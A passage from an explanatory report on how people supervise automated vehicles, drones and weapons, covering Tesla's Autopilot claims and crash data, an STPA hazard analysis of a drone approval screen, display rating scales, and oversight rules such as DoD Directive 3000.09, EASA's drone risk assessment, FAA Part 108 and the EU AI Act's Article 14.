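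Tesla then sued to overturn the ruling, and the case appears to be still open. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the DMV never proved that consumers were misled. Teoh's survey is some evidence that they were, since nearly half of the drivers drew a wrong conclusion from the name. However, those drivers saw only the name, while a Tesla buyer also sees warnings. Participants in Singer and Jenness's experiment were closer to a buyer's position because they all received the warnings, and the emphasis still made a difference. But that experiment used invented names.

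Proving which buyers saw a particular claim is harder. A federal appeals court ruled that buyers could no longer sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement on its website (Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The decision did not address whether the claims had misled any of them.

### How manufacturers answer

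Tesla says that both its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, and its manual calls Autopilot's steering a hands-on feature. These statements fairly answer the charge that Tesla hides the rule, but they are a weak response to NHTSA's finding, because nearly everyone in Singer and Jenness's experiment knew the rule too. Advertising can also undercut the warning. Fortune (2026) reports that Homendy showed the hearing a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed.

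Manufacturers also point to driver monitoring, which can use steering-wheel sensors to detect hands and a camera to check whether the driver is facing the road. Most users in the IIHS survey found attention reminders helpful, and most agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer once they knew the purpose. But the Autopilot drivers in NHTSA's files crashed while satisfying the checks that Tesla used before the recall. Detecting a hand on the wheel doesn't show that the driver is looking ahead, and a camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking ahead has understood what they see. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB asked for monitoring that detects distraction better. It also concluded that an updated version of Ford's system would not have prevented either crash, according to CBT News.

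KTVZ reports that Ford noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in its system, and that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol. The alcohol matters, since a drunk driver might have crashed any car. But the lack of defects doesn't answer the criticism, because a system can work exactly as designed and still lead people to stop watching.

NHTSA found gaps in the data behind what would be Tesla's strongest reply, that cars crash less with Autopilot on. Tesla publishes crash rates with and without its technology, usually as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device went off. It mostly learns only of crashes like these, and airbags deploy in 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. It can also miss a severe crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks the antenna.

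Even with perfect counts, the comparison would be unfair if people use Autopilot on easier roads. As a made-up example, suppose every car has 0.2 crashes per million miles on freeways and 1.0 in cities, whether or not the automation is on.

| | Share of miles on freeways | Share in cities | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 90% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Automation off | 40% | 60% | 0.68 |

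In this example, the automation makes no difference to safety, yet the cars using it seem to crash less than half as often. Even if it raised the risk on both kinds of road by a quarter, its crash rate would be only 0.35. A fair comparison would need the miles driven on each kind of road, in similar weather and by similar drivers. NHTSA did not calculate such a rate either. Its finding that attentive drivers could have avoided many crashes would stand even if Autopilot had prevented others.

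### From car owners to trained operators

The percentages from these surveys should not be applied to control-station operators, because an employer can select its operators, test them, forbid phones and check recordings, and a carmaker cannot do this with its customers. Trained operators are also unlikely to judge a system by its brand name, although an enthusiastic instructor might lead them to overestimate what it can do, as the AutonoDrive video did with its viewers.

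Other results depend less on who the operator is. Professionals may also forget limitations they never encounter, which is a reason for regular drills. Automated steering that switches itself off while the car keeps its speed could surprise any operator. The Tempe crash showed that training does not guarantee attention.

An employer can also collect the data that the Autopilot files lack. It knows how many hours each operator works and can log every takeover, including those that prevented a crash. If operators took over less often and missed more planted faults, the employer would know they were paying less attention, even if nobody had crashed.

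## Analyses and rules applied before a system is used

Fleet logs and crash files build up only after people start using a system. Before then, a designer can analyse the interface on paper, ask operators to rate it, and watch them work with it in a simulator. Regulators and armed forces decide how much of this work is compulsory and who has to see the results.

### A hazard analysis of one approval

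Many control stations have the operator approve what the automation plans to do. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) calls this a "deterministic checkpoint", where an operator or trusted software can review the planned behaviour before it goes ahead, though this gives no protection if the approval is wrong.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a command can cause harm even when every component works. Nancy Leveson developed it at MIT, and she and John Thomas set out its four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they get, lists the ways each command could be unsafe, and then looks for the causes of each unsafe command.

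In an invented case, a storm blocks a drone's route home from a pipeline inspection. The drone circles while its planning software works out a detour and sends it to the operator, who is also supervising another drone. The drone has 25 minutes of battery left and the detour takes 18. The company requires drones to land with at least 5 minutes of battery in reserve. The operator's screen shows the detour on a map, the forecast "Lands with 7 minutes left", and buttons to approve or reject the detour.

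The losses to prevent are injuries on the ground and the destruction of the drone. The operator's approval goes to the planning software, which sends the route to the autopilot, and the screen shows the drone's position and the software's forecasts. The approval can be unsafe in four ways:

| The approval is | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The operator approves a detour through closed airspace because the software has an old map | The drone meets other aircraft |
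| Withheld | The operator overlooks a sound detour, and the drone keeps circling | The battery runs out |
| Too early | The operator approves before the software has finished checking for traffic | The drone meets other aircraft |
| Too late | The operator approves after circling has used up the spare battery | The drone lands inside its reserve, or short of home |

STPA also covers commands that stop too soon or last too long, which matters for a brake pedal but not for a single press of a button.

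The operator approves the plan too late because the display does not update. The software calculated once, when it sent the plan, that the drone would land with 7 minutes of battery. Each minute of circling uses a minute of battery, so the operator has 2 minutes to approve the plan before the drone starts using its reserve. If the other drone needs attention for 4 minutes, the screen still shows 7 minutes when the operator returns and approves the plan, but the drone will land with 3.

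The analyst can turn this cause into a requirement that the station recalculate the reserve for every waiting plan at least every 10 seconds, show how long the operator has left to approve the plan, and refuse approval once the reserve would fall below 5 minutes. A tester can check this by leaving a plan on the screen for two minutes and ten seconds and then trying to approve it.

The refusal is an interlock, but it leaves the drone with no route that the operator can approve after two minutes. The drone then keeps circling, which is the "withheld" row of the table. The analyst has to go through the table again, and would probably add a requirement that the software offer a shorter route or a nearby landing place before the time runs out.

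STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, and it finds only what the analysts think to ask about. It also can't predict whether a busy operator will notice the countdown.

### Ratings and user trials

Test pilots have rated how aircraft handle on the Cooper–Harper scale since 1969. The pilot answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the workload is tolerable, to reach a rating from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). In *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays* (2010), Donmez, Cummings and colleagues adapted the scale to rate how well a control station's display helps the operator take in information, make sense of it and decide what to do.

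In a trial of the scale, 86 per cent of participants said it had helped them identify flaws in a display, and 32 per cent said they could not have identified the flaws without it. Versions written for one type of mission had no major advantage over the general version, so a company with several kinds of robot could probably use the general version for all of them.

These figures measure participants' opinions of the scale, and people can only mark a display down for flaws they notice. An operator who always approved plans promptly would have no reason to complain about the frozen battery forecast. In the transparency experiments, too, people's opinions of a screen poorly predicted how well they used it.

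A user trial can expose such a flaw because researchers can create the conditions that trigger it. They could have operators fly whole missions in a simulator and keep them busy with a second drone while a plan goes out of date. They could then record how many operators approve the outdated plan, along with the usual measures of awareness and workload.

Trials are much better at finding common errors than at showing that an error is rare. If operators handle 60 out-of-date plans without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 plans without a mistake, and more if the same few people handled them all.

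### The American military's rules

The US military has had a rule about the interfaces of autonomous weapons since 2012, when the original version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, required an interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give "traceable feedback on system status", and to provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

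The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaces "traceable" with "transparent". It also adds an example of an understandable interface, one that clearly shows what operators need to do and "which actions the system will perform". That would have been useful to the Patriot crews who shot down the F-18 in 2003. But the new clause begins with "such as", so a manufacturer could argue that its interface is understandable in some other way.

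Breaking Defense describes the 2023 revision of the directive as a clarification that imposed no major new limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 instructing the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, concerned that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit operators' judgement. No replacement appears to have been published by early December.

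The directive does not cover unarmed robots, but the 2021 guide does. Several of its short safety precepts are relevant to the Nogales crash. Under these precepts, an operator should verify the state of the system before starting a task, and the design should prevent "hazardous system mode combinations or transitions". A designer who applied the second precept to the transfer between consoles should have found the problem with the condition lever. Another precept calls for common controls for similar functions, but as worded it doesn't address the opposite fault, in which one lever controls two unrelated functions.

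### Rules for civilian robots

In the European Union, an operator who wants to fly a drone outside the low-risk category must usually complete a Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted the current version, 2.5, in 2025. The assessment assigns the flight to one of six levels, which determines how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives. Two of the objectives concern protection against human error and recovery from it. At every level except the lowest, another objective requires a human factors evaluation showing that the interface suits the mission.

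The United States still has no general rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed one, called Part 108, which would let qualified operators make such flights without a separate waiver for each case, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. When the FAA reopened the proposal for comment in January 2026, it asked about right of way and how crewed aircraft broadcast their position, but not about control stations. An executive order had set a deadline of 2 April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), but the FAA missed it. On 3 December, four days before a second deadline set by Congress, the final text was still with White House reviewers, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

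The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, a person supervising an autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless warehouse truck, may remotely start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, but may not give it any other command. Removing the other commands is the strongest protection against wrong inputs.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. Few of the robots in the accidents above would fall under Article 14 directly, because the Act excludes military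 systems and leaves cars and civil drones to their own safety laws.

| Rule | Showing the system's state | Protecting against wrong inputs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Transparent feedback on status; which actions fall to the operator and which to the system | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | The armed service certifies that it has trained its operators |
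| Safety precepts (2021) | The operator verifies the state before a task and knows when autonomous behaviour is in use | Only valid commands from whoever is in control; no hazardous mode changes; a way to abort | Only qualified and trained people operate the system |
| European drone assessment | Clear information that does not confuse or unduly tire the crew | In normal conditions, no single input takes the aircraft outside its safe limits | Crew can handle abnormal and emergency situations |
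| Part 108 (proposed) | Details left mainly to industry standards | High-level commands instead of manual flying | A training programme for operators of larger or more complex flights |
| Machinery Regulation | A "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and movement; alerts to danger | Remote commands work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or by camera | Instructions for training, where necessary |
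| AI Act, Article 14 | Enough information to understand the system's limits and spot anomalies | A person can override the system or stop it safely | Users of the system assign competent, trained overseers (under Article 26) |

Article 14 is designed to let people correct the machine, but it contains little to protect against their errors. An override can itself be a wrong input, as when the Watchkeeper crew overrode a drone that was flying correctly. One exception is the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, where the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

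### What counts as proof

These rules differ more in the evidence they demand than in what they want from an interface.

| Rule | Evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests; before use, a demonstration that the interface and training let operators exercise judgement | Three senior officials, unless the system is exempt |
| Safety precepts | A record of the precepts followed, with engineering reasons for any departure | The official who accepts the risk |
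| European drone assessment | Inspection or analysis at the low standard; a demonstration or simulation at the medium and high ones | At the high standard, EASA or an independent body witnesses the evaluation |
| Part 108 (proposed) | The manufacturer's declaration that the aircraft meets accepted standards; the operator's training records | The FAA |
| Machinery Regulation | A risk assessment, a technical file and a declaration of conformity | Usually the manufacturer; an independent body for some categories |
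| AI Act | Technical documentation that includes an assessment of the oversight measures | The provider for most listed uses; an independent body for some others |

The safety precepts are recommendations, so a programme can depart from any of them if the responsible official accepts the risk. The guide also states that it does not offer comprehensive advice on human systems integration, the discipline that fits equipment to the people who use it.

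Directive 3000.09 looks the most demanding because senior reviewers must verify the interface before anyone uses the weapon, but this review has large exemptions. It does not apply to operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base against sudden attacks by engaging objects such as missiles, so a new version of the Patriot would probably be exempt. The armed service would still have to build an understandable interface, but it would check its own compliance. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

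Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Shortly before the 2023 revision, a Pentagon official confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Months after the revision, DefenseScoop was still trying to find out how the department was carrying out the new version (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the government to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. Which weapons need a review is also unclear, because that depends on definitions that Tan (2026) argues need updating in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

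The European drone assessment has the most sensible progression. A company can evaluate the control station for low-risk flights by inspecting it, but for riskier flights it has to show people using it. An inspector might well approve the frozen battery forecast, because the figure is correct when it first appears. A simulation would be more likely to expose the problem, provided the operator has other tasks.

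### General wording or measurable limits

Nearly all these requirements are general. A phrase like "readily understandable" can apply to both a missile battery and a hand-launched drone, and it still applies when touchscreens replace levers. A fixed number that suits one machine can be wrong for another. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop. That is reasonable on a motorway, but it would have been too long for the Watchkeeper crew, who cut the engine six seconds after the drone abandoned its landing.

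Manufacturers may also design a system to meet a numerical requirement but lose sight of the requirement's purpose. Tesla's system could measure whether drivers had their hands on the steering wheel, but drivers could pass this check without watching the road.

A generally worded requirement is weak because a poor display can meet it. The Watchkeeper's main display showed an alert about the abandoned landing, so its makers could fairly have said that it gave feedback on the drone's status. A measurable requirement might be that 19 out of 20 trained operators notice an abandoned landing within three seconds while the camera video is on. Testing the display against that requirement could have exposed the weak alert before the crash, without any argument about what "transparent" means.

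The law should probably set a general duty, and manufacturers should derive measurable limits, such as the ten-second recalculation above, from a hazard analysis of each system. The EU's product laws and the proposed Part 108 already leave much of the detail to technical standards, which regulators can revise more easily than a law. However, a manufacturer could choose limits it knows it can meet. An independent witness, which the European drone assessment requires at its highest standard, would help if the witness could also challenge those limits.

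### Whether rules reduce errors

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these rules reduced operators' errors. Part 108, the Machinery Regulation's section on supervision and Article 14 do not apply yet, so it is too early to test their effects. Directive 3000.09 is 14 years old, but neither its reviews nor counts of operators' errors before and after it are public. Comparing European drone flights subject to different levels of checks would be misleading, because the flights with the strictest checks are also the most dangerous.

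The Machinery Regulation may give researchers a better opportunity. They could compare similar machines sold before and after January 2027 by counting how often a supervisor starts one while somebody is in its way. For this comparison, companies would have to start collecting records from the older machines now.

Until then, the experiments on operators are the best guide to which requirements are likely to work, and they cast doubt on one part of Article 14. That part requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A manufacturer might try to achieve this with a warning in the manual or on the screen. But in Bahner's experiment, most students who had heard such a warning and had never seen the aid fail missed its first failure. A requirement that overseers practise with planted failures would be better supported by evidence, and an inspector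 could check the training records.
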